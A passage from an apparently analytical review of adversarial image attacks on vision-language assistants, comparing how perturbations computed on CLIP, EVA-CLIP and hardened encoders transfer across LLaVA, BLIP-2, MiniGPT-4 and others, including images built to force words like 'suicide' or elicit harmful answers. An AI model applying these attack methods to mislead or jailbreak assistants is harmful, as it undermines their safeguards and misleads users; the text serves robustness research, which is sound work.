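| OpenAI CLIP | Otter | 30.9 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP | LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 31.5 | 22.1 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 32.0 | 24.4 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | BLIP-2 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
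| EVA-CLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 32.5 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | InstructBLIP | 31.1 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Further-trained encoder | mPLUG-Owl2 | 32.6 | 21.1 | – | 17.1 |

Scores fell by 10 to 16 points on every assistant. Even an unrelated caption scores above zero, and the results don't include that baseline, so the severity of the drop is hard to judge. VT-Attack's lead over the older encoder attack is modest, at about one point in the EVA-CLIP group and one to three in the OpenAI group.

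The last row is for mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers trained its encoder further. The attackers used that finished encoder, not the public one. They left out the third term, which requires a matching text encoder. The result shows that further training gives no protection if the developer then publishes the weights. We can't infer from it whether images computed on the untouched public encoder would have worked.

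For Otter, the researchers also judged the answers by hand, using ten prompts for each kind of task. VT-Attack succeeded on 91.4% of brief captions, 82.8% of requests for detail and 71.5% of short questions such as "Is there a mobile phone in this image?" With random noise in place of the attack, 9% to 13% of the answers were wrong. Images computed through the whole assistant succeeded on 81.2% of brief captions, but only 17.4% of requests for detail and 13.7% of short questions.

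VT-Attack seems to destroy the content of the picture without replacing it with anything definite. Different assistants gave unrelated descriptions of the same altered image, but their descriptions should have been similar if the image had a consistent false meaning. Some of LLaVA's replies were little more than the word "the" repeated. With such an image in the conversation, LLaVA also failed to answer the unrelated question "What is artificial intelligence?" Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's simple projector passes on the corrupted vectors with little filtering.

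### An attack that needs no caption and no task

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, simplified the method further. Their attack has a single aim, which is to make the patch vectors of the altered image point in a different direction from the original ones:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\cos\big(f(I+\delta),\, f(I)\big)$$

The attacker needs the picture and the encoder's weights, but no caption, text encoder, question or language model. Mei and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps on 500 images with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, well below the 8/255 of the earlier work. The table shows averages for OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. CIDEr, the caption score, measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other two rows show accuracy in percent.

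| Test | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | Loss at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO, CIDEr) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

The caption results are striking. Shifting each colour value by at most two steps out of 255 removed about nine tenths of the score.

The question-answering results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The 75.7% loss it highlights is for TextVQA, where the assistant has to read small details. On general questions the loss was 45.2%, and VT-Attack did more damage at the same budget, bringing the average down to 26.5. Many of those questions have a yes-or-no answer, so an assistant that can't make out the picture will still get a fair number right. Mei and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the language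 model gives more weight to the words of the prompt when answering questions than when writing captions (an average attention of 0.47 against 0.35) and slightly less to the image (0.08 against 0.10). The difference in attention to the image is too small to explain much by itself.

They also give a mathematical argument that the damage must get past the projector. If the projector is a single matrix *W*, and the attack changes the encoder's output by $\Delta z_v$, then the change in what the language model receives, $\Delta z_m$, satisfies

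$$\|\Delta z_m\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale any vector. Mei and colleagues report a value of about 0.6 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which would mean that at least 60% of the change reaches the language model. However, the proof covers only projectors that are a single matrix, like the one in the first LLaVA, and LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them. The proof doesn't apply to BLIP-2's Q-Former either. Where it does apply, it guarantees that the language model's input changes but doesn't guarantee that the answer will.

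### Why the patch vectors matter more than the summary vector

Because LLaVA discards the summary vector, an attack on it can affect the answer only through side effects. There are some, because all the vectors pass through the same layers, and pixel changes that move one tend to disturb the others. Mei and colleagues measured the difference on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, whose caption score is 115.5 without an attack:

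| Vectors attacked | Caption score at 2/255 | Caption score at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector only | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| Both | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Patch vectors only | 10.8 | 7.1 |

Adding the summary vector to the target made the attack weaker, because part of the small perturbation budget then went toward changing a vector that the language model doesn't use.

The paper also derives a limit on how far an attack on the summary vector moves the patch vectors. Together, they move at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the summary vector, where *n* is the number of patches. That is 19% for 256 patches and 12.5% for LLaVA-1.5's 576. The derivation assumes a single layer in which every patch attends roughly equally to every other, and a weight matrix with a norm close to 1. Mei and colleagues measured a norm of 1.23, which raises the 3 to about 4. The formula is a rough guide at best, and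 the experiment is better evidence.

How the attacker measures the change matters about as much as which vectors are attacked. When Mei and colleagues attacked the patch vectors using Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the caption score at 2/255 was 46.9, slightly worse for the attacker than attacking the summary vector with cosine similarity. They suggest that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate on a few dimensions to which the projector may be insensitive. VEAttack's advantage over VT-Attack on captions may therefore come partly from its loss function, since VT-Attack uses either squared distance or KL divergence. On general questions at 4/255, KL divergence worked better than cosine similarity, reducing accuracy to 33.2% compared with 38.4%.

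Assistants with a Q-Former are different because BLIP-2's Q-Former reads the summary vector as well as the 256 patch vectors. On MiniGPT-4, which uses the same module, attacking only the summary vector cut the caption score from 94.0 to 5.4. VEAttack, which attacks the patch vectors, cut it to 10.0 according to the paper's results table or 13.7 according to its text, so it was no improvement by either figure.

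### What an encoder-only attack costs

How much time an attacker saves by skipping the language model depends on the method. Mei and colleagues compared running times for the COCO captioning test on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, estimating the times for the whole-assistant attacks from a subset of the images:

| Attack | Model used in the computation | Hours | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack (APGD) | Whole assistant | 25.5 | 13.1 |
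| Combination of several attacks | Whole assistant | 41.9 | 3.1 |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | Encoder | 65.0 | 12.2 |
| VEAttack, 100 steps at 4/255 | Encoder | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| VEAttack, 50 steps at 8/255 | Encoder | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The paper's headline figure, an eightfold saving in time, compares the last row with the combined attack. The last row is a version of VEAttack that takes half the usual steps and doubles the perturbation budget. At 4/255, VEAttack is about five times as fast as the combined attack and three times as fast as the standard attack. The combined attack is still the most damaging of the five, which qualifies the earlier finding that encoder attacks outperform attacks through the whole assistant. VT-Attack is the slowest because it takes 1,000 steps, so leaving out the language model saves time only if the attack doesn't then need many more steps.

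Putting the language model back into VEAttack brought little benefit. The running time on 500 COCO images rose from 52 minutes to over three hours, while the caption score at 4/255 rose from 7.1 to 7.3, which is slightly worse for the attacker. On a second set of captioned photographs, the score fell from 6.3 to 5.4, which is better for the attacker.

Using the same image for every question saves further work. When Mei and colleagues computed images through the whole assistant to spoil its answers to general questions, accuracy on those questions fell from 74.5% to 25.3%, but the caption score fell only to 58.5. One set of VEAttack images lowered accuracy to 38.4% and the caption score to 7.1. An attacker who has the whole model and knows the question in advance can do better by optimising for that question, but one who doesn't know what the user will ask is probably better off attacking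 the encoder alone.

### The missing comparison

An attacker with access only to the encoder can do serious damage to assistants that contain it. In 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* still found assistants built on the original CLIP severely vulnerable to perturbations of 8/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes CLIP as a foundation of various current assistants.

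But Cui and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues in their main experiments all tested each assistant on images computed on its own encoder. They measured *A*, the success rate with a shared encoder, and for Otter also *C*, the rate of wrong answers without a real attack. None of them measured *B*, the success rate with a different encoder, in these tests. For Otter's captions, *A* is 91.4% and *C* is 8.9%, which is compatible with either a low or a high reuse share. The share would be 14% if images computed on EVA-CLIP had fooled Otter 80% of the time, and 93% if they had fooled it 15% of the time.

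Comparing the groups in the VT-Attack table can't replace the missing test, because each group was attacked through its own encoder. Wang and colleagues already had images computed on OpenAI's CLIP and on EVA-CLIP, and assistants that used each encoder, so they only had to run each set of images on the other group. Cui and colleagues could have done the same. Mei and colleagues did test some images on assistants with other encoders. They found that hardened encoders made better surrogates than the original CLIP, while the larger encoders from mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL made very poor ones. But these tests used budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, so they can't supply the missing *B* for the main experiments, which used 2/255 and 4/255.

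## Keeping the encoder and changing the language model

When a victim model uses the same encoder and preprocessing as the attacker, the attack's success depends on a projector and a language model that the attacker may never have seen. This case matters because most studies of encoder-based attacks assume that the victim has the surrogate's encoder or a very similar one, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

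An attacker needs little more than the shared encoder to make an assistant misdescribe a picture, and Mei and colleagues did it without using a language model. Making the assistant say a particular word, or behave in a way its developers tried to prevent, is much less reliable, even when the victim uses the same encoder.

### Forcing a chosen word

Cheng and colleagues computed images on two surrogates, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, both of which use the language model Vicuna-7B. They tested the InstructBLIP images on eight other assistants that use the same encoder, EVA-CLIP, and the LLaVA images on five that use OpenAI's CLIP. The tested assistants' language models came from several families and had between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters.

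The attack ran through the whole surrogate and tried to make it answer "describe the image" with a word unrelated to the picture. The target word for one set of images was "suicide", as an example of harmful content. For another it was "unknown", as a way for people to stop assistants from reading their photographs. Each set used the same 300 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 steps.

Cheng and colleagues compared this plain attack with several versions that vary the picture during the computation. Their own version, TATM (Typography Augment Transferability Method), prints random dictionary words on the picture at each step before calculating the gradient, so the perturbation has to work whatever words appear on the picture. The finished image contains the perturbation but not the printed words.

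The table groups the thirteen victims by family. The middle columns give the percentage of replies that contained "suicide", from the least to the most affected victim. The last two columns give the average CLIPScore for replies to the "unknown" images, which measures how well a reply fits the original photograph.

| Victims | Word appears, plain attack | Word appears, TATM | Fit, no attack | Fit, plain attack |
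|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (4) | 12–22% | 43–64% | 24.2 | 17.2 |
| InstructBLIP (2) | 23–26% | 58–66% | 26.6 | 18.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 (2) | 7–9% | 26–27% | 27.2 | 18.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2) | 2% | 10–13% | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (3) | 1–3% | 19–26% | 26.7 | 22.0 |

No victim used the word when given the unaltered photographs, so the attack caused even the low figures. On the five LLaVA victims, the plain attack produced the word for only two to eight of the 300 photographs. TATM did far better but still failed on most photographs for eight of the thirteen victims.

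Sharing the surrogate's language model made little visible difference. Under the plain attack, the word appeared in 8.6% of replies from MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B and 16.6% of replies from BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B, an unrelated language model of similar size. The projector may matter more. All eight victims in the first group and their surrogate use BLIP-2's Q-Former or a version of it, while LLaVA's developers train a new projector for each language model. An effect of the projector would fit the order of the rows, but Cheng and colleagues did not test for one, and the two groups also differ in their encoders.

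The wording of the request mattered little. When the researchers replaced "describe the image" with 100 rephrasings, TATM's success rate changed by less than six percentage points on eleven of the thirteen victims, but fell by 12 and 16 points on the two InstructBLIP victims. Those two also lost 16 and 10 points in a test with a blur so narrow that, at the stated settings, it leaves the pixels practically unchanged. Their results probably vary that much for reasons unrelated to the attack, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between two individual victims doesn't mean much.

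### Misdescribing the picture

The LLaVA-1.5 victims almost never said the chosen word, but the plain attack damaged their descriptions about as much as BLIP-2's. The fit between reply and photograph fell by 6.9 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by 7.0 on BLIP-2. No attack in this comparison pushed a victim's score below 15, which is probably close to the score of a completely unrelated reply. If we treat 15 as the floor, the plain attack removed 58% of the fit above it on LLaVA-1.5 and 68% to 76% on the families that use EVA-CLIP. That difference is modest compared with the difference in success rates for the chosen word, which were 2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 7% to 26% on the EVA-CLIP families.

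The comparison is imperfect because the two measurements use images with different target words, and a reply containing "unknown" also fits the photograph badly. The tables don't show how often the victim models replied "unknown". If LLaVA-1.5 produced it as rarely as it produced "suicide", those replies would account for only a few tenths of a point of the fall, and wrong descriptions would account for the rest.

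A method that is better at forcing a chosen word can be worse at spoiling descriptions. DIM, one of the other versions, is an older technique that randomly resizes the picture at each step. On LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna-7B, it raised success with the chosen word from 2.7% to 25.3%, but it damaged the descriptions less than the plain attack did, leaving a fit of 23.7 instead of 21.7. The same happened on the smallest BLIP-2, where the word appeared in 49.2% of replies instead of 21.6%, and the fit was 20.7 instead of 17.0.

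DIM also helps explain why the plain attack fails. It raised the success rate to between 19% and 25% on the LLaVA-1.6 victims, but only to about 5% on the LLaVA-1.5 victims. LLaVA-1.6 cuts images into tiles, so its encoder doesn't receive the image as the attacker prepared it. DIM has an advantage there because it tolerates resizing. The LLaVA-1.5 victims use the same encoder and image preparation as the surrogate, so their low rates must come from the projector or the language model.

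Words are harder to force than descriptions, plausibly because no ordinary photograph has "unknown" as its description. An image whose vectors resemble those of another real picture should mislead every assistant that uses the same encoder. But an attacker who optimises for "unknown" through one assistant can end up with vectors that resemble no real picture and produce the word only with that assistant's projector and language model.

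A picture of the printed word would be an exception, since an assistant might read it out. TATM prints words while computing its perturbations, so the perturbations may partly imitate printed text, but Cheng and colleagues don't examine this.

### What the study counts as the same encoder

*Transfer Attack for Bad and Good* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the final version of this study, concludes that transfer "exists in cross-LLM scenarios with the same vision encoder". The tables in the 2024 version can't show whether transfer requires the same encoder, because they pair each surrogate only with victims that have its type of encoder.

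The 2024 version includes a misleadingly named "cross vision encoder" test. The researchers computed each image on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 together, then tried it on the same thirteen victims. With TATM, this attack succeeded more often on almost all of them than a plain attack on the same two surrogates. But the surrogates already covered both types of encoder, so the test doesn't measure how an image performs on an encoder that the attacker left out. In terms of the reuse share, the study provides *A* and a *C* of zero, but no *B*.

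Its "fixed vision encoder" category is also broad. By definition, the encoders must share a structure but can differ in size. Every victim actually has an encoder of the same size as its group's surrogate, but the developers of the three LLaVA-1.6 victims trained theirs further. This training did not visibly protect them against TATM, which forced the word more often on LLaVA-1.6 than on LLaVA-1.5. The study doesn't explain why.

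### Images meant to change behaviour

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a more ambitious attack, in which a single image would make an assistant give harmful answers to many different requests and then do the same to other assistants. They used more than 40 open assistants, including 18 that they built by combining each of six language models with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2). This collection suited the question because each encoder appeared with at least six language models.

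Images were computed on 30 of these assistants, one assistant at a time. Every image worked on the assistant it was made for, and none worked on any other. This was true even when assistants shared an encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The attacker could set every pixel to any value, so the failures can't be due to a perturbation budget.

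Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between nearly identical assistants. The assistants had the same CLIP encoder, language model and random initial projector weights, and differed in one detail of their training. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful their answers were. The attack image scored about 87.5% on the assistant it was computed on.

- **More training data.** On three assistants trained with additional datasets, the score rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60%. Between a third and three fifths of the attack's added effect survived.
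- **Longer training.** After one pass over the training data, the researchers computed an image on the assistant and tried it on later versions of the same assistant. The effect faded with each further stretch of training. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack, so roughly a sixth of the effect remained.
- **A different order of training.** Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image computed on an assistant of the second kind had no effect on one of the first kind.

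All of these assistants had the same encoder, since training changed only the projector and the language model. The third comparison is the most informative because training the projector alone leaves the language model unchanged, so the two assistants differed only in their projectors when joint training began. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how an assistant passes visual information to its language model is critical for transfer. However, joint training then changed the language models in different ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the projector's effect.

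An earlier study by Niu and colleagues claimed that such images do transfer, including to LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this, partly because the study counted any reply that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a success, which would include nonsense. It also gave no figures for the assistants without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of its examples without an image, LLaVA gave almost the same answer. The study's success rate of about 25% on LLaVA was also close to the rate they had measured on their own assistants without an attack.

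### Where the effect gets lost

The encoder and preprocessing are unchanged, so the effect must disappear in the projector or the language model. Gupta and colleagues used assistants from the same collection to try to find out where.

In a comparison using 100 pictures, the assistants' vectors differed after the projector, but assistants with the same language model had highly similar vectors by its last layer. Each language model seems to have learned to process its own projector's encoding.

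If the projector is the obstacle, skipping it should help attacks transfer. Gupta and colleagues skipped it by optimising an image's projected vectors directly, using only the language model, and this time the attack transferred to other assistants. The attack is unrealistic because a user can upload a picture but can't insert vectors after the projector. It also probably works only between assistants whose language models are closely related. In a separate experiment, the researchers optimised input vectors for language models that different developers had trained independently, and those attacks almost never transferred.

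The language models share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with text. Gupta and colleagues computed a piece of text on two assistants and tested it, without any image, on 14 others. It succeeded every time on some victims and never on others. It succeeded somewhat more often when the language models came from the same family, while sharing a vision encoder had little or no effect. General resistance to attack in the language models therefore can't explain why the images failed.

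How similar two models are depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had no precise definition of "highly similar" assistants. Gupta and colleagues tried two measures on language models. Average cosine similarity measures whether two models' vectors for the same text point in the same direction. It was above 0.9 for versions of one model that had gone through different further training, and attacks transferred well between these versions. It was below 0.05 for independently trained models. CKA measures whether two models arrange a set of texts in the same pattern, ignoring any rotation. Some independently trained pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA. This fits Gupta and colleagues' mathematical argument that a rotation leaves ordinary inputs unaffected but makes an attack on the internal vectors fail.

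*Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025) provides more evidence. It introduced DynVLA, a method that, like Cheng and colleagues' attack, was used to try to make assistants reply "unknown". DynVLA varies how the surrogate connects visual information with language while computing the image, rather than varying the picture. Success on BLIP-2 rose from around 10% with the baseline attack to more than 70% in the best case. Techniques that only improve the optimisation, such as adding momentum so that each step continues partly in the direction of the last, didn't help. Varying the pixels helped somewhat, but less than varying the connection. We would expect this ranking if attacks usually fail because they depend on one assistant's way of connecting images to language.

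The projector can't be the whole explanation, though. Gupta and colleagues mention that Rando and colleagues also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start instead of attaching a separate encoder through a projector. They suspect that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this. Transfer may depend on whether two language models receive images in the same form, and the projector may be the most common reason they don't.

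### Overfitting to the surrogate

The failures could also come from overfitting, in which an attack exploits accidental details of the one model it was computed on. The usual remedy is to compute the image on several models at once, so that the details of any single model matter less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three different groups of eight assistants, and each image worked on all eight assistants in its group but on none outside it.

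This doesn't rule out overfitting, because eight assistants may be too few. The researchers found that computing an image for eight assistants took no more steps than computing one for a single assistant, which suggests that the attacker still had plenty of freedom. They note that a well-known text attack, which chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, has roughly $10^{100}$ possible combinations, while the number of possible 512 × 512 images has about 1.9 million digits. With so many images to choose from, an attacker can find one that exploits peculiarities of all eight assistants without exploiting anything they share with a ninth.

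TATM and DIM vary only the image and leave the surrogate's encoder, projector and language model unchanged, yet both make far more victim models output the chosen word than the plain attack does. These gains are further evidence that the plain attack transfers poorly partly because it overfits the surrogate.

The overfitting and projector explanations are compatible. When the surrogate and the victim share a frozen encoder, any features the attack overfits to that the victim lacks must be in the projector or the language model. The final experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues fits this. They computed images on groups of nearly identical assistants and tested them on an assistant left out of the group. Success grew with the size of the group and came close to the maximum with eight assistants. The exception was the assistant whose developers had first trained the projector alone. Even an image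 computed on all eight others had no effect on it.

Attackers with better methods may still find images that change behaviour across many assistants. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim such attacks are impossible, and they say limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated ones. TATM and DynVLA have since made it much easier to force single words from assistants that the attacker didn't use to make the image. Neither covers the harder task that Schaeffer and colleagues set, where one image has to change an assistant's answers to many different requests.

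## Changing the encoder while keeping the rest of the assistant

An image that misleads one assistant often misleads others with the same encoder, but the *B* in the reuse share has to be measured on assistants with a different encoder. The most direct way to do this is to build several versions of one assistant, each with a different encoder, and test the images computed on each version against all the others.

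### One assistant with four encoders

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) changed LLaVA's encoder in *Robust-LLaVA*. All their versions started from the same language model and went through the same training, which fitted a new projector to each encoder and also adjusted the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper by three of the same researchers, contains the same results, so the two papers count as one experiment.

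One version of the assistant uses OpenAI's CLIP. The other three use hardened encoders, which their developers trained on adversarially altered images to make them harder to fool. FARE is a copy of CLIP that its developers trained further for only two passes over the training images, keeping its vectors close to CLIP's. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are larger encoders from another team. Both use the same training recipe, but they share no weights with each other or with CLIP.

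The attack was untargeted and ran through the whole assistant. For each picture, the researchers looked for a perturbation that made the correct captions as improbable as possible for one version, then showed the altered picture to all four versions. The table gives the caption scores (CIDEr) at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the percentage of its normal score that each version lost.

| Images computed on | CLIP version | FARE version | AdvXL-H version | AdvXL-G version |
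|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 (−98%) | 114.1 (−3%) | 108.4 (0%) | 109.8 (−1%) |
| FARE | 44.9 (−65%) | 19.1 (−84%) | 105.3 (−3%) | 104.6 (−5%) |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 (−12%) | 96.6 (−18%) | 44.1 (−59%) | 95.1 (−14%) |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 (−10%) | 100.2 (−15%) | 93.1 (−14%) | 46.6 (−58%) |

Each version's performance fell most on adversarial images computed against that same version. Both papers conclude that the choice of encoder largely determines whether an attack transfers, and that sharing a language model adds little to transfer. They also describe transfer as high between CLIP and FARE, strong between the two AdvXL encoders, and limited between these two pairs.

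The figures support the general conclusion better than they support the description of the groups. Transfer between CLIP and FARE is high in only one direction. Images computed on FARE removed 65% of the CLIP version's score, while images computed on CLIP removed 3% of the FARE version's. Transfer between the two AdvXL encoders is weak in both directions. AdvXL-H images removed 14% of the AdvXL-G version's score, less than the 18% they removed from the FARE version in the other group. Sharing a training recipe but not weights therefore gave the attacker no visible advantage.

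Answers to general questions (VQAv2) followed the same pattern. At 8/255, each version lost between 48% and 66% of its accuracy on images made to attack it. The CLIP version lost 41% on images made to attack the FARE version, but no version lost more than 9% on any other set of transferred images.

### The reuse share in this experiment

The percentage drop in caption score can serve as a proxy for the success that an attack adds, although the caption score itself isn't a success rate. The drop is zero when the attack changes nothing, and it accounts for each version's different starting score.

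The fairest comparison is between the two AdvXL versions, because they are about equally hard to attack. One lost 59% to images made against it and the other lost 58%, while each lost 14% to images made against the other. A difference in robustness therefore can't explain why the transferred images did less damage. The reuse share is about 76% with either version as the victim.

The share is higher with a smaller budget. For images computed on either AdvXL encoder and tested on the other three versions, it ranges from 79% to 92% at 4/255 and from about 70% to 83% at 8/255.

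The share is above 99% for images computed on the original CLIP and tested on the AdvXL versions. This pairing is the closest to a real attack, in which someone downloads CLIP and hopes it resembles the victim's encoder. But the AdvXL encoders are hardened, so images computed on CLIP might have failed on them even if the two kinds of encoder shared many weaknesses.

### What the swap leaves open

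Hardening either encoder can distort the results. A hardened victim resists small perturbations from any source, which lowers *B*. A hardened surrogate may raise *B*, because an attacker has to make more substantial changes to fool it, and those changes may also affect other encoders. The experiment doesn't include a pair of ordinary encoders from separate training runs, such as CLIP and SigLIP, so it doesn't measure how well attacks transfer between them.

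The figures for *A* have a different problem. The researchers computed each image using a whole assistant and then tested it on that same assistant, so the damage includes anything the attack gained from that assistant's own projector and language model. Testing the images on a second assistant with the same encoder but a separately trained projector would give a fairer *A*. The difference may be small for wrong descriptions, which carried over fairly well between assistants in Cheng and colleagues' tests, but it makes the reuse shares somewhat too high.

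The finding about the language model is also tentative. The versions began with the same language model, but training then changed it separately in each one. Results on the hardened versions provide little evidence about the language model's role either, because most of the perturbation's effect disappears before reaching it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compared the projected vectors of altered and unaltered pictures. Their cosine similarity was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 with a hardened encoder in an assistant that had also been adversarially trained.

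The CLIP version is more informative because its encoder is easy to disturb and its language model has the same origin as the others. If a shared language model helped attacks transfer, AdvXL images should have reduced this version's score sharply, but they reduced it by only 10% to 12%.

This result is more surprising because CLIP and the AdvXL encoders represent similar information about ordinary pictures. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues trained a single linear layer to convert other encoders' vectors into CLIP's. After this conversion, the AdvXL encoders could match pictures to category names much as CLIP does, yet their weaknesses overlap little with CLIP's. Gupta and colleagues found a similar mismatch between language models.

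### Replacing CLIP with hardened copies of itself

Mei and colleagues also swapped encoders when they tested VEAttack, their encoder-only attack. They ran it on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP and with two hardened copies, FARE and TeCoA. Researchers usually put these copies into a finished assistant without retraining the rest of it. If Mei and colleagues did the same, only the encoder differed between versions of each assistant.

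The table shows the loss in caption score on LLaVA-1.5 at 8/255. A plus sign means that the score rose.

| Images computed on | CLIP version | TeCoA version | FARE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −97% | +4% | −2% |
| TeCoA | −81% | −71% | −75% |
| FARE | −66% | −38% | −53% |

The results for CLIP and FARE closely match those of Malik and colleagues. In both experiments, images computed on CLIP removed nearly all of the CLIP version's score and 2% to 3% of the FARE version's, and images computed on FARE removed about two thirds of the CLIP version's. The attack in the first experiment went through the whole assistant and the other used only the encoder, so the agreement suggests that the pattern comes from the encoders and that attacking through the whole assistant didn't inflate *A* much.

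The victim's own encoder wasn't always the best surrogate. Attack images made with TeCoA lowered the FARE version's score by 75%, compared with 53% for images made with FARE itself. The ranking was the same on OpenFlamingo. An attacker may therefore do better with a closely related encoder than with the victim's own. Both encoders are copies of CLIP with further training, so this doesn't show that an unrelated encoder would work as well.

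FARE is CLIP with further training, so a successful transfer between them counts as encoder reuse. This kind of reuse can be unreliable. In the tests, FARE's short further training kept its vectors close to CLIP's but still blocked nearly all the damage from images computed on CLIP. Whether an attack survives evidently depends on the kind of further training as well as the distance from the public network, which Chin and colleagues measured. Ordinary further training, like that of Qwen3-VL's encoder, isn't designed to resist attacks and might leave much more of the attack intact.

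### Why direction matters

Mei and colleagues call their result a "Möbius band" because hardening an encoder protects the assistant that uses it but also makes the encoder a better tool for attacking others. To explain this, they measured how far an attack moved the patch vectors over its 100 steps. Images optimised on FARE moved CLIP's vectors a long way early in the attack, while images optimised on CLIP barely moved FARE's. They infer that an attacker can fool FARE only by changing features that many encoders depend on, whereas CLIP also has fragile features of its own that are easier to exploit.

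Hardening probably explains part of the difference, but this explanation doesn't fit the AdvXL results well. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are hardened too, yet images computed on them reduce the CLIP version's performance by only 10% to 12%, compared with 65% for images computed on FARE. If hardening alone produced perturbations that disrupt any encoder, the AdvXL images should have done far more damage. FARE's success against CLIP therefore seems to depend partly on their shared weights. The attack also did less damage to the AdvXL versions than to the FARE version, so weaker perturbations may account for some of the gap.

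Mei and colleagues also tested images from the three CLIP encoders on assistants with other encoders, using a budget of 16/255. MiniGPT-4 uses EVA-CLIP, and mPLUG-Owl2 uses a further-trained encoder. Qwen-VL, an early assistant from Alibaba, uses a larger CLIP-type encoder called CLIP-bigG.

| Images computed on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
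| CLIP | 55.2 (−43%) | 124.9 (−6%) | 131.2 (−5%) |
| TeCoA | 11.0 (−89%) | 96.4 (−27%) | 102.7 (−26%) |
| FARE | 8.9 (−91%) | 88.0 (−33%) | 101.4 (−27%) |

Images computed on the ordinary CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's score by only 5%, or seven points, even at this large budget, although the paper gives Qwen-VL as an example of an assistant that such images can compromise. Some of that fall may be sampling error, because the scores without an attack come from the full test set and the scores under attack come from 500 pictures. Several hardened versions of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo scored about four points higher under an attack computed on CLIP than without one, and a fall of seven points isn't much larger than that. Only images computed on the hardened copies of CLIP clearly lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL.

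We can calculate a rough reuse share for the ordinary CLIP by taking *A* from LLaVA-1.5, where the attack removed 97% of the score. The share is 56% with MiniGPT-4 as the different-encoder victim, 94% with mPLUG-Owl2 and 95% with Qwen-VL. The budget was twice as large for these three assistants as for LLaVA-1.5, which probably makes the shares too low. But the assistants also have different projectors and language models, which may account for some of the fall in damage and so make the shares too high.

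MiniGPT-4 is the clearest case of an attack on an ordinary CLIP encoder misleading an assistant built on a separately trained one, EVA-CLIP. Tests by Cui and colleagues suggested that EVA-CLIP may be easier to disturb than most encoders. The 56% may therefore be due as much to EVA-CLIP's weakness as to the general similarity of separately trained encoders.

The interpretation of the mPLUG-Owl2 result depends on where the model's encoder came from. If the developers started from OpenAI's CLIP, the result shows that further training can remove nearly all the benefit of reuse, even without hardening. If they started from another encoder, it is an ordinary failure of an attack to transfer between different encoders. Mei and colleagues group mPLUG-Owl2's encoder with the non-CLIP ones.

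### Why the larger encoders make poor surrogates

In the opposite direction, Mei and colleagues found that images computed on the larger encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL mostly failed on other assistants. The asymmetry is clearest with MiniGPT-4, which lost 43% of its score when given images computed on ordinary CLIP. It is less clear between CLIP and the larger encoders, since the ordinary CLIP images barely affected mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL either.

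The Möbius-band explanation doesn't account for this by itself, because it contrasts hardened encoders with ordinary ones, and the original CLIP is also ordinary. To extend the explanation, we would have to assume that attacks on the larger encoders exploit more specific weaknesses than attacks on CLIP do. The measurements of patch vectors covered only CLIP and FARE, so they don't test that assumption.

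Attacks may transfer less well from a larger encoder, because it may have more peculiarities to exploit and other encoders are less likely to share them. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* gives this some support, as it reports better transfer from a smaller CLIP. But transfer between the AdvXL encoders, which differ in size, was about equal in both directions.

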